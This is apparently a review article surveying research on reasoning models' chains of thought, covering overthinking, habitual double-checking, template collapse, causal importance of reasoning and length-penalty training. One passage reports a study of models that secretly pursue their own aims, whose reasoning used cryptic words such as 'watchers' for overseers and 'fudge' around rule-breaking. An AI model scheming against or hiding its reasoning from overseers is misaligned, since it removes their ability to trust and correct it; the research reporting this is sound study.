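Marjanović and colleagues had R1 attempt 30 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, 50 times each, and grouped the attempts at each problem by the length of the reasoning. On many problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. A similar pattern appeared when R1 multiplied numbers of 7 to 11 digits. It was always right with numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong with more than twelve, however long it reasoned.

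Correct chains were also shorter on average than incorrect ones. This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors. The researchers suggest two explanations. In one, the model takes a wrong path early and keeps trying until it gives up, so the error causes the extra length. In the other, the model finds the right answer, wrongly rejects it during a check, and ends with a different one, so continuing does cause the error.

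Limiting the length of the reasoning provides better evidence of waste. On the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, R1 wrote 1,388 tokens on average without a limit. The researchers could cut its output by nearly half with little loss of accuracy by interrupting the reasoning and asking for an answer.

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), an early study of R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, reports that the models changed approach more frequently on harder problems and in incorrect answers, often using the word "alternatively". It argues that they abandoned promising approaches too early. A long chain can therefore contain too little reasoning about any one idea.

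### CogTest and the "habits of mind"

*Towards Understanding the Cognitive Habits of Large Reasoning Models* looks for a wider range of patterns. It uses 16 "habits of mind" from a 2005 framework by Costa and Kallick, which describes how people behave when they solve problems well. These habits are virtues, unlike the rat's habit of pressing the lever, and include persisting, managing impulsivity, thinking about thinking, and finding humour.

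The researchers built a benchmark, CogTest, with 25 tasks for each habit. Each task had to give the habit a chance to appear without mentioning it. Most tasks for the thinking habits came from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but those for persisting were harder problems from AIME. For the remaining habits, GPT-4.1 wrote realistic tasks following the researchers' guidelines. One empathy task is to reply to a student who has stopped attending sessions and is "just dealing with a lot".

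A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the chains of thought. It had to quote a sentence that clearly showed the habit before deciding whether the habit was present. This makes the scorer less likely to report a habit that isn't there. However, one sentence is enough, so a long chain has more chances to be marked as showing the habit than a short one.

The study compared 13 reasoning models with three ordinary models told to write out their thinking first. The ordinary models did well on thinking and communicating with clarity and precision, but were far behind the reasoning models on habits such as thinking about thinking. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 showed most of the habits often, though it responded "with wonderment and awe" in only 8 of 25 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini had noticeably different profiles from the others. OpenAI releases only summaries of o4-mini's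 reasoning, which may leave out the sentences the scorer needs.

Models of different sizes in Alibaba's Qwen3 family had very similar profiles, and so did models trained to imitate R1. More surprisingly, Qwen3 resembled R1, and the two wrote nearly the same sentences about the absent student. The researchers suggest that GRPO training may have led both models to the same patterns, or that Qwen3's training text may have included the output of earlier models. Either way, the patterns are learned, as the weak version of the claim requires, but reward is the cause only under the first explanation.

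CogTest cannot show that a pattern is a habit in the psychologists' sense. Its tasks suit the habits they measure, so a high score means that a model makes a move where the move is appropriate. Testing whether the model also makes the move where it is useless would require tasks where the habit doesn't help.

The researchers also gave five reasoning models 200 harmful requests and compared the chains that led to harmful answers with the rest. "Taking responsible risks" was more common before harmful answers in all five models. In Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, a ByteDance model, it appeared in 42.0% of the chains that led to harmful answers and 8.5% of the others. The widest gap was in DeepSeek-R1, where "listening with understanding and empathy" appeared in 80.8% of the chains that led to harmful answers and 3.3% of the others.

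The researchers suggest that models may recognise a risk and go ahead anyway. A more mundane explanation is that a model has to consider what the user wants and how to provide it when it complies with a request, but has little to work out when it refuses. The "empathy" may just be part of complying, in which case it could help detect harmful answers without causing them.

### Stock phrases and odd words

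The phrases that mark these moves vary little. In an example from Marjanović and colleagues, Qwen3 adds three values of a function and gets the right answer, 14/3. It then writes "Wait, is that right?" and repeats the addition. It writes "Let me double-check each function value" and recalculates all three. After "I think that's it", it checks the signs and the addition again. It finds no errors in any of these checks.

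OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved the same problem in a few lines without checking its work. Its chains generally lack the "Wait" cycles of R1 and Qwen3, so those cycles come from how particular models were made and aren't required for mathematics. But gpt-oss also did best with chains of medium length, and its correct chains were shorter than its incorrect ones, so the link between length and error can't depend entirely on "Wait" cycles.

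Reasoning text can contain phrases that, unlike "wait" and "let me double-check", make little sense in ordinary English. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) presented a study of models that secretly pursue their own aims, conducted jointly with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. According to The Decoder, the reasoning text in the study used "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" far more often than ordinary web text does, sometimes in cryptic phrases such as "disclaim illusions". A chain of thought that OpenAI published from a related experiment contains the sentence "They can inspect vantage of conversation".

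Most of the unusual words are unlikely to be a secret code, because their meanings seem to shift with context. The Decoder reports that "illusions" and "overshadow" changed meaning from one passage to the next. Bronson Schoen of Apollo, in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, likewise described a vocabulary that changes with context and never becomes stable. Some words do seem to have a settled use. According to The Decoder, "watchers" often stood for human overseers, and "fudge" accompanied rule-breaking.

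Schoen also said that the words become much more frequent during training meant to improve a model's abilities. The increase was faster on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on tests of the model's alignment, so the words are probably not just a response to being tested for deception. They may be by-products of outcome reward, if they tend to accompany success or increase along with something else that training rewards.

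Alternatively, the words may help the model without having a fixed meaning. Schoen's tentative explanation draws on Google DeepMind research into how reasoning models retrieve knowledge stored in their weights. Safety training that acted directly on the reasoning text could also have produced some of the repetition. Adele Lopez, commenting on 1a3orn's *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), thinks the behaviour is less alien than it looks, since people can be incoherent in private thought but avoid babbling nonsense aloud because it is embarrassing.

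The by-product explanation best fits the idea of a stored habit, but a word's frequency isn't enough to distinguish this explanation from the others. If the words help, removing them should make the answers worse.

### Measuring overthinking

Overthinking is continuing to reason after the answer has stopped improving, and the simplest way to measure it is by the length of the reasoning. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) starts from this definition of overthinking and looks for wasted reasoning on simple questions in many subjects, because earlier work had mostly used mathematics.

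*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) combines two scores, one for answering easy questions accurately with few thinking tokens and one for accuracy on hard questions. This keeps it from favouring models that never reason, as a measure of brevity alone would. Models that do no separate thinking answer between 81% and 97% of the easy questions correctly, so these questions need little thought. The same models do badly on the hard questions. GPT-4o, for example, gets 95.3% of the easy questions and 9.8% of the hard ones right, and its combined score is 17.8 out of 100.

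Another approach is to find the point where the right answer first appears, as Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) did in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, the first broad study of overthinking. When they asked QwQ-32B-Preview for the sum of 2 and 3, it produced 13 solutions. It gave the right answer within 39 tokens and then continued to 901 tokens, counting objects, subtracting, and converting the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

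Their measure, outcome efficiency, is the share of tokens the model needed to reach a correct answer for the first time:

ξ = (1/N) · Σ σᵢ · T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ

N is the number of questions, Tᵢ is the length of the response to question i, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer. σᵢ is 1 if the response contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For 2 + 3, the efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%. Chen and colleagues also measured how many tokens went into solutions that used a new strategy. By that measure, the response was 35.8% efficient, because its 13 solutions included seven different strategies.

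The table compares two reasoning models with Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, on primary school problems (ASDIV) and on MATH-500.

| Problems | Model | Accuracy | Solutions per response | Tokens | Outcome efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | Llama-3.3-70B | 95.6% | 1.0 | 166 | 95.6% |
| ASDIV | QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9% |
| ASDIV | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9% |
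| MATH-500 | Llama-3.3-70B | 75.4% | 1.0 | 553 | 75.4% |
| MATH-500 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 93.0% | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3% |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 2,704 | 51.0% |

R1 used about five times as many tokens as Llama on both sets, but it was only 1.5 percentage points more accurate on the easy problems, compared with 21 points on the harder ones. The models differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap in accuracy.

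Chen and colleagues also found that the models produced more complete solutions when the problems were easier. R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the two easiest levels of MATH-500 and 3.9 on the two hardest. If the models checked according to need, the numbers should go the other way. This is some of the best evidence from reading alone that repeated checking is habitual. (It doesn't contradict the finding that rumination increases with difficulty, because a model can repeat the same phrases many times without completing a solution.)

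However, the efficiency score relies on hindsight. When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct in more than 92% of cases. In the rest, a later solution was the first correct one, so further attempts were occasionally worth making. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites work which found that reflection mostly confirms the existing answer and rarely changes it.

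### A signal that the reasoning could stop

The case for calling long reasoning a habit is stronger if the model has some indication that it could stop and continues anyway. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, looked for such an indication. They first measured the ratio of the step where the right answer first appears to the total number of steps. If the answer first appears in step 12 of 20, the ratio is 0.6, and any ratio below 1 means that the model continued past the answer. Each of three models did so in more than half of its correct responses on MATH-500. In one response, the answer appeared after 500 tokens and the model wrote another 452.

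The threshold behind the figure of more than half is lenient, because each new line counts as a step and one line after the answer is enough. The average amount of wasted text therefore matters more than the number of responses that contain any. The two stronger models did not do substantially better than the weakest, a small model trained to imitate R1. One of the stronger two was that same small model after further reinforcement learning, which had improved its mathematics but done little to stop it from continuing past the answer.

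To find the signal, Huang and colleagues changed how a model chooses its words. Normally a program draws each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns, and so follows one path. Their search keeps several partial texts at once. It extends each with its most probable next tokens, and retains the texts with the highest average log-probability from the beginning:

Φ = (1/k) · Σ log π(yᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

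Here yᵢ is the i-th token, k is the number of tokens so far, and π is the model's policy. The search stops when a retained text reaches the marker that ends the chain of thought.

Huang and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 problems from MATH-500. Ordinary random sampling gave 84% accuracy with an average response of 3,419 tokens. The search with four partial texts gave 92% with 2,609 tokens. When they ranked the texts only by the probability of the latest token, responses shrank to 2,129 tokens but accuracy fell to 79%, so stopping early did not by itself cause the improvement. As the search widened, the end marker consistently ranked first among the candidates when it appeared in the texts with a high average probability. They conclude that the model "implicitly" knows when to stop and that ordinary sampling hides this.

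Sampling could hide a model's ability to end its reasoning earlier. For example, if the end marker had a 20% chance at each point where the reasoning could reasonably end, ordinary sampling would run past the first three such points about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A search that compares whole texts can keep the one that stopped at the first point.

Saying that the model "knows" when to stop overstates the result, because the search also chooses among different lines of reasoning, and some of the gain in accuracy must come from choosing a better line. Eight per cent of the answers were still wrong, so a confident ending doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Even so, the experiment supplies part of what a devaluation test needs, because the model's probabilities contain usable information that the reasoning can end, yet the model often continues when it generates token by token. Huang and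 colleagues then trained models partly on these shorter chains, and the models became more concise without losing much accuracy.

SAGE, a step-by-step version of the search, mainly improved accuracy for stronger models on harder problems and mainly saved tokens for weaker models on easier ones. The largest model in the study has 8 billion parameters and dates from 2025. How much the most capable models of 2026 overthink remains to be measured. Long chains may also be useful in ways these measures miss. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* mentions Google research in which reasoning models produced internal debates between different points of view, which lengthened the reasoning but improved accuracy.

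### Different moves for different questions

In *InjectRBP*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether four Qwen3 models use roughly the same mix of moves for every kind of question, as they would if they followed one fixed routine. They split each chain of thought at its blank lines and sorted the pieces into six moves: stating the objective, progressing, summarising, exploring, verifying and concluding. They then counted sequences of three moves. The table gives the average number of times per response that Qwen3-32B explored three times in a row or verified three times in a row.

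| Questions | Triple exploration | Triple verification | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 1.67 | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.89 | 1.04 | 0.86 |
| AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | 3.49 | 3.27 | 1.07 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.53 | 1.07 | 0.50 |

Qwen3-32B's ratio of exploration to verification was about two and a half times as high on science questions as on programming tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models adapt, exploring more widely in science and going step by step in mathematics. But in the 14- and 8-billion-parameter models, the ratio was at least as high on the AIME mathematics problems as on the science questions, so difficulty may matter as well as subject. Repeated exploration and repeated verification were among the most common sequences on every set, so the models appear to vary the proportions of a few common moves.

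Wu and colleagues also made models follow mixes of moves taken from other question sets, by inserting the words that start each move. Qwen3-8B scored 63.3% on AIME with the mix from MATH, 57.8% with the mix from science and 56.7% with the mix from programming. The MATH mix should score highest if each mix suits its subject, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between the MATH and science mixes is less than two problems. They also optimised the mix using records of which sequences had led to correct answers. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME from 55.3% to 64.0% but made almost no difference on MATH. If the gain is reliable, the models' usual mix was not the best available.

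Variation between subjects is evidence against a single routine but is compatible with the weak version of the claim. Programming and science questions contain different cues, and each could trigger its own stored routine. Hu and colleagues also cite a finding that the length of a reasoning chain often depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, not on how much computation it needs.

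### Habit or sound method

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't show what it would have written if a check had been useless. Suppose one model double-checks every sum out of habit, and another does so only when it is likely to have made a mistake, which is a sound method. On a set of difficult sums, their chains of thought could be identical, so even a careful count of "Let me double-check" would not show which model was which.

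The usual ways of counting reasoning strategies depend on how the text is worded. Wu and colleagues sort each piece of text by its opening words, so a paragraph that starts with "Wait" counts as verification even if it verifies nothing. CogTest relies on explicit statements, and its designers acknowledge that it may miss habits that affect the reasoning without appearing in the words. Marjanović and colleagues found cases where R1's final answer did not follow from its reasoning, so even a careful reader of the chain may be wrong about what produced the answer.

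## Experiments that train models and track their reasoning

A finished chain of thought shows which steps a model takes, but not how training led to them. To find that out, researchers train a model and measure how its reasoning changes during training. Outcome reward scores only the answer, so training could produce reasoning that no longer depends on the problem, or answers that no longer depend on the reasoning. Two studies from April 2026 each found a different one of these failures.

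### Template collapse

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act over several turns. At each turn, the model reads the current state, writes its reasoning and chooses an action. The tasks were Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back; FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a slippery grid; and others in mathematics, web search, online shopping and programming. Most runs trained Qwen2.5-3B for up to 400 rounds, typically with 16 attempts at each of eight problems per round.

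Developers often monitor such training through entropy, a measure of how varied the model's reasoning is. The usual measure compares only the model's attempts at the same problem, so it can miss reasoning that is the same for every problem. A standard identity separates the two kinds of variety:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the problem (strictly, everything the model has read so far) and Z is the reasoning it writes. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning across all problems, and H(Z | X) is the variety among attempts at a single problem. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning reveals about which problem the model was working on.

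Suppose there are 64 equally common problems. One model has four equally likely reasoning texts for each problem and never uses the same text for two problems. That makes 256 texts, so H(Z) is 8 bits, of which H(Z | X) is 2 and I(X; Z) is 6. A second model uses the same four equally likely texts for all 64 problems. The usual entropy measure, H(Z | X), is the same for both models, but the second model's I(X; Z) is zero because its reasoning doesn't depend on the problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues call this condition template collapse.

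The researchers estimate mutual information with a matching test because it can't be calculated exactly for long texts. They take a batch of problems and the reasoning the model wrote for each. For each piece of reasoning, they calculate the probability that the model assigns to it after each problem in the batch, then match it to the problem that makes it most probable. With 64 problems, random guessing succeeds 1.56% of the time, so a score near that level means the reasoning contains almost no information about its problem. A second version of the test measures how much more probable the reasoning is after its own problem than after the batch as a whole.

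The test is better at detecting collapse than at confirming good reasoning, because a chain of thought that repeats the numbers in a problem, as DeepSeek-R1 does in its problem definition, is easy to match to that problem even if everything after that is boilerplate.

When Wang, Gui and colleagues trained models without any remedy, the matching score fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. They then compared runs with different training settings. One mutual-information measure had a moderate rank correlation with the success rate (+0.39), while the correlations for the entropy measures were between −0.11 and −0.14. Part of the +0.39 may come from their own remedy, because some of the runs applied it at different strengths and it tends to raise both mutual information and success.

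The reasoning also became shorter in all eight runs they examined for length, which they regard as another sign of collapse. This is weak evidence, because one of the eight was a Sokoban run that used the remedy, and Hanna and Corrado's theory predicts that an agent will think less as its direct responses improve, even without collapse.

### Why the reasoning drifts from the problem

The proposed explanation starts from a feature of GRPO's arithmetic, which is that the algorithm learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. But reward isn't the only thing that changes the model. The training objective usually includes a penalty for departing from a reference version of the model, and sometimes a bonus for entropy. These terms pull on every chain of thought about equally, whatever the problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues call the part of an update that comes from real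 differences in reward the signal, and count the problem-blind terms as noise, along with the effects of chance. They show that the size of the reward-driven part has a limit:

|g(x)| ≤ C · √Var(R | x)

Var(R | x) is the variance of the rewards for problem x, and C is a constant. When the variance is small, the other terms dominate the update. The model then learns to write fluent and varied text that need not fit the problem. (The bound applies to rewards measured from their average. GRPO's further division by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, though it can't create a signal where all the rewards are equal.)

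To test this, they sorted Sokoban problems by reward variance and trained four separate models, each on a different quarter of the problems.

| Problems used for training | Success rate | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

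This is good evidence that problems with little variance in reward teach the model less and leave its reasoning less dependent on the problem. The evidence that the problem-blind terms cause this loss of dependence is weaker. When the researchers varied the strength of those terms, entropy changed more than mutual information did, and the models rarely reached high mutual information. If the terms were making the model reason the same way about different problems, weakening them should have restored high mutual information.

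Their remedy is to update the model only on the most informative problems. In each round, they rank the problems by reward variance and keep the top ones until these account for a set share of the total, such as 90%. In the main setting, this raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% and on FrozenLake from 67.0% to 77.9%. It made almost no difference on two mathematical tasks where the model already scored above 92%. With GRPO instead of PPO, the filter helped on Sokoban but lowered the FrozenLake score by three points. The filter works best when some problems have much higher variance than others, because otherwise it discards useful data nearly at random. It also loses its advantage when the environment is so random that luck produces most of the variance.

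The researchers also tried keeping every Sokoban problem but training only on the best and worst attempts at each. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, but the mutual-information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. A model can therefore succeed more often while its reasoning becomes less specific to the problem by this measure.

Template collapse is the clearest case so far of reasoning that varies little across problems. Sokoban puzzles have different layouts, so reasoning that would fit any of them can't be guiding the moves very well. But if the explanation is right, the template took over where reward provided little information, and past reward did not store it directly. Bouton's rats offer an imperfect parallel. They formed habits when the reward was predictable and kept pressing to get the food when it was not. However, a group of attempts that all fail also has no variance in reward, and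 rats don't form a habit of pressing a lever that never delivers food.

### Answers that do not need the reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, examined the other end of the connection. They cut a chain of thought short at each token, make the model answer at once, and record the probability of the answer that it eventually gave. Their measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is:

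CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS( p_k ‖ p_T )

T is the number of tokens in the chain, p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after all of them. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. CIR is close to zero if the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.90 before reasoning and 0.95 at the end, and high if the answer becomes likely only in the last few lines.

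The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could use the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out, once with the original question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer both times. A chain can pass even with steps missing, so a score near zero means the text is very vague.

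Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles. They chose tasks the model could sometimes solve but had not mastered. The model had already learned to follow instructions but had no earlier training with outcome reward. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. Tasks where the reasoning mattered more before training tended to be those where it mattered more afterward, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

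In one task, the model had to apply a series of operations to a matrix, such as mirroring and cropping. Its accuracy improved during training, but its reasoning shrank to a general plan that left out the intermediate matrices. In a geometry task, by contrast, the model wrote out slopes and line equations and used them to find its answer, and CIR rose.

The researchers then trained the model to answer directly, with no reasoning. The reasoning version was on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than the direct version on tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. This strongly supports the view that the low scores identify reasoning the model did not need. It also fits the thought MDP, in which thinking helps only if it leads to better actions than acting at once.

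Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Plausibly, the model could not make such large gains through shortcuts, though the tasks differ in many other ways.

The model wrote useless chains partly because the prompt told it to reason before answering, so they are not clear evidence of a habit. CIR also averages over the whole chain. A model that works out the answer halfway through and then checks it for the other half will get a lower score than one that stops, even though its early reasoning was essential. Only a score near zero implies that the whole chain made no difference.

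The problem is fairly easy to correct. For eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first trained the model to imitate reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without showing it the final answers, and then applied outcome reward as before. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without any, and SR rose from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy rose from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. So the model could learn to use its reasoning on these tasks, but outcome reward alone had not taught it to.

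A second remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward. Raising either score generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome reward alone. A model could inflate its SR score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the chains after removing paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. These rewards did not reliably help on tasks where the model's initial accuracy was close to zero.

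### Choosing among patterns that already exist

Training could make a model better at each of its approaches to a problem, or make it choose the good approaches more often. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate these two effects. Their tasks included long sums, hard mathematics problems, and an easy form of Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They sorted the model's solutions into patterns, such as checking after every inequality or checking once at the end. To measure how well a pattern worked, they gave the model the beginning of a solution that used it and let the model finish.

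Training changed how often the model used each pattern. On Countdown, it mostly stopped using one unsuccessful pattern and switched to the most successful one. On the long sums, it used the best pattern almost exclusively. The success rate within a pattern often stayed about the same, most clearly on Countdown. A related analysis, *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs*, also finds relatively stable success rates. It adds that training mainly changes a small number of critical tokens, which is consistent with the large effect of a single opening word such as "Okay".

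In their theory, Chen, Li and Zou assume that each pattern r has a fixed success rate p(r). Training then ends with the model using the patterns for a question q with these probabilities:

π_opt(r | q) = (1/Z) · exp( p(r) / β ) · π_ref(r | q)

π_ref is the model's policy before reinforcement, β is the strength of the penalty for departing from it, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one pattern succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%, and the model initially uses the better one in only 10% of its attempts. With β at 0.1, training raises that share to about 45%. With β at 0.001, a more typical value, the model ends up using the better pattern practically every time. But a pattern that the model never used before stays at zero, however good it would have been.

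This is close to literal caching. Training stores a preference among ways of reasoning, based on how often each has succeeded, and the model later uses that preference without working out again which way is best. The formula still allows a different preference for every question.

The theory also explains how a second-best pattern can persist for a long time. Suppose three patterns succeed 90%, 70% and 40% of the time, and the model uses them in 5%, 25% and 70% of its attempts. Its overall accuracy is 50%. In the simplest form of this training, the push on a pattern is its share of attempts multiplied by its success rate minus the overall accuracy. That gives 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 for the best pattern and 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 for the second-best. The second-best pattern gets the stronger push at first because the model uses it more. Training starts to push against it only when overall accuracy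 rises above 70%. Chen, Li and Zou prove that this delay can become extremely long if the best pattern is rare enough at the start. Training on good examples first can shorten the delay by making the best pattern more common.

### The usual pattern and the best one

If training stores a preference for a reasoning pattern, that preference may be wrong for a particular problem. In *Group Pattern Selection Optimization*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that about 98% of the reasoning from seven models fell into three broad patterns: solving directly, reflecting and verifying, and exploring several solutions. Most models reflected and verified by default. The researchers then told models which pattern to use. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained to imitate R1, scored 33.3% on AIME 2025 by default and 36.7% when told to explore several solutions. On the easier MATH-500,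 it scored highest by default.

They also calculated how well two models would do using the best pattern for each question, and found a large improvement. This figure probably overstates how much choosing better patterns could help, because they identified the best pattern after seeing the results. Suppose three patterns are equally good on a question, each succeeding half the time, and the model tries each four times. The highest of the three success rates will average about 70% through luck alone. Comparing patterns across whole benchmarks is safer, and by that measure the default was only a few points worse than the best pattern.

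The GPSO training method has the model try each problem with four different instructions. Three of them each prescribe a reasoning pattern, and the fourth leaves the choice to the model. The method finds the instruction that produced the most correct answers and updates the model only on the attempts that used it. It hides the instruction during the update, so the model learns to use the pattern without being told. Average scores over four benchmarks rose by 0.8 to 3.2 points, with the smallest gain in the strongest model, Qwen3-8B.

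Not all of this gain came from choosing patterns. GPSO also drops the penalty for departing from the reference model, and Wang, Song and colleagues found that dropping it helped. With the penalty in place in both cases, trying several patterns added 2.9 points for one model and only 0.4 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The latter scored 1.3 points higher when the method did not select the best pattern. The experiment supports the claim that a model's usual way of reasoning is often not the best one for the problem, but it gives much less support to the idea that the models have learned to pick the right one.

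### Whether training adds new skills

The theory of pattern selection assumes that training doesn't make the model any better at carrying out a pattern. This assumption is part of a wider dispute over whether training on outcome reward gives a model any ability it didn't already have.

Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two models of similar size on Countdown. Qwen2.5-3B improved far more than Llama-3.2-3B, and it already tended to verify its work and backtrack before the training. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples of those behaviours, it caught up. This worked even when the examples ended in wrong answers, so the behaviours seem to have mattered more than correct solutions.

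Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models solved more problems when given many attempts. A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. On this view, training makes rare successes common and may eliminate some others. The measure also counts lucky guesses, which is a concern when the answers are short numbers.

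Forcing a base model to start its response with the word "Okay" made it slightly more accurate than a version trained by reinforcement, so here too the base model was already capable of most of what that training added.

By contrast, *ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, reports that after much longer training on a wider range of tasks, a model solved some problems that its starting model had failed in every attempt. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), models that already knew a set of simple text operations learned through reinforcement to combine them, and then handled longer combinations than they had practised.

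The 2026 GPSO results also provide evidence against pure selection, though Wang, Song and colleagues present their method as a way to select patterns. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved from 33.3% to 40.0% by default, while the share of its solutions that explored several approaches rose only from 10.0% to 12.5%, which can't easily explain the gain. The model also improved within each pattern, from 26.7% to 36.7% when told to solve directly and from 33.3% to 38.3% when told to reflect and verify. The test has just 30 problems with four attempts at each, so the largest of these changes amounts to 12 attempts out of 120. The model may also have become better at matching patterns to problems without changing the overall shares. Still, the results suggest that the success rates within patterns were not fixed.

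The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A model that learns to combine operations it already knows gains a new ability made from existing ones. Selection probably explains much of what short training runs achieve, especially on tasks the base model can sometimes solve, but longer training can apparently do more. Either result is compatible with the weak version of the claim about habits, since reward stores a way of reasoning in both cases. The strong version fits selection better, because a model that has only learned which familiar approach usually works has little else to try when that approach fails.

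### Retraining for shorter reasoning

If long reasoning is a stored response, it matters how firmly training has stored it. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, changed it in about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. They gave a correct answer this reward, and a wrong answer nothing:

reward = 1 − α · σ( (length − mean) / standard deviation )

The mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same question, so a hard question that needs a long answer carries no extra penalty. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the setting α controls how much length matters. Because α is below 1, a long correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

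In one experiment, researchers trained two sizes of model distilled from R1 on 3,200 mathematics problems, with a penalty for long responses whose strength was set by a parameter, α. With α at 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's average response on the MATH problems fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by about one point. With α at 0.2, it used 77% fewer tokens than a model trained without the penalty on the easy GSM8K problems, but only 22% fewer on the harder AIME problems. The original model took more than a page to add 1 and 1, while a model trained with the penalty answered within a few tokens.

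The retrained model shortened its reasoning most on the problems that needed the least, which suggests that much of the earlier length was unnecessary and not deeply fixed. But this doesn't show that the original model was reasoning for a purpose. The devaluation test withholds the food so that the rat can't learn from the result of pressing. A new reward for short answers allows that kind of learning, so the result measures how quickly the model can replace a habit, without showing whether its original reasoning was habitual.

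The models in this experiment had also learned their long reasoning by imitating R1, without any reinforcement of their own. Their responses became shorter on MATH and AIME even with α at zero. Arora and Zanette suggest that this may be because the models had no earlier reinforcement or because the training problems were too easy. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) also reports that reinforcement without a length penalty made responses more efficient, and that a penalty shortened them further. Outcome reward can therefore remove habits learned by imitation as well as create new ones. These results don't show how easily developers could shorten the reasoning of a model that had acquired it through long reinforcement.

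With α at 0.4, responses shrank quickly and accuracy fell further than at lower settings. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, was also harmful. When every answer to a question is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division magnifies even tiny differences to full size, so a small α no longer keeps the pressure to shorten answers weak. *DLER* nevertheless cut output by more than 70% and exceeded the accuracy of earlier methods with a very simple penalty, a limit on length. It attributes the losses in earlier work to poor optimisation rather than to the simplicity of the penalty.

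*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that, with outcome reward alone, a correct answer receives the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000. This explains why useless checks can persist, but not why they would become more common. Under GRPO, that happens only if they appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for this imbalance while training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. They went through each chain of thought sentence by sentence to find the first point where a program could extract the correct answer. Accuracy rose during training, and so did the number of words associated with checking, both before and after that point. Successful attempts at a problem repeated their final answer more often than unsuccessful attempts at the same problem.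 This difference was slight early in training, but it could grow because GRPO gives every token of a successful answer the same credit.

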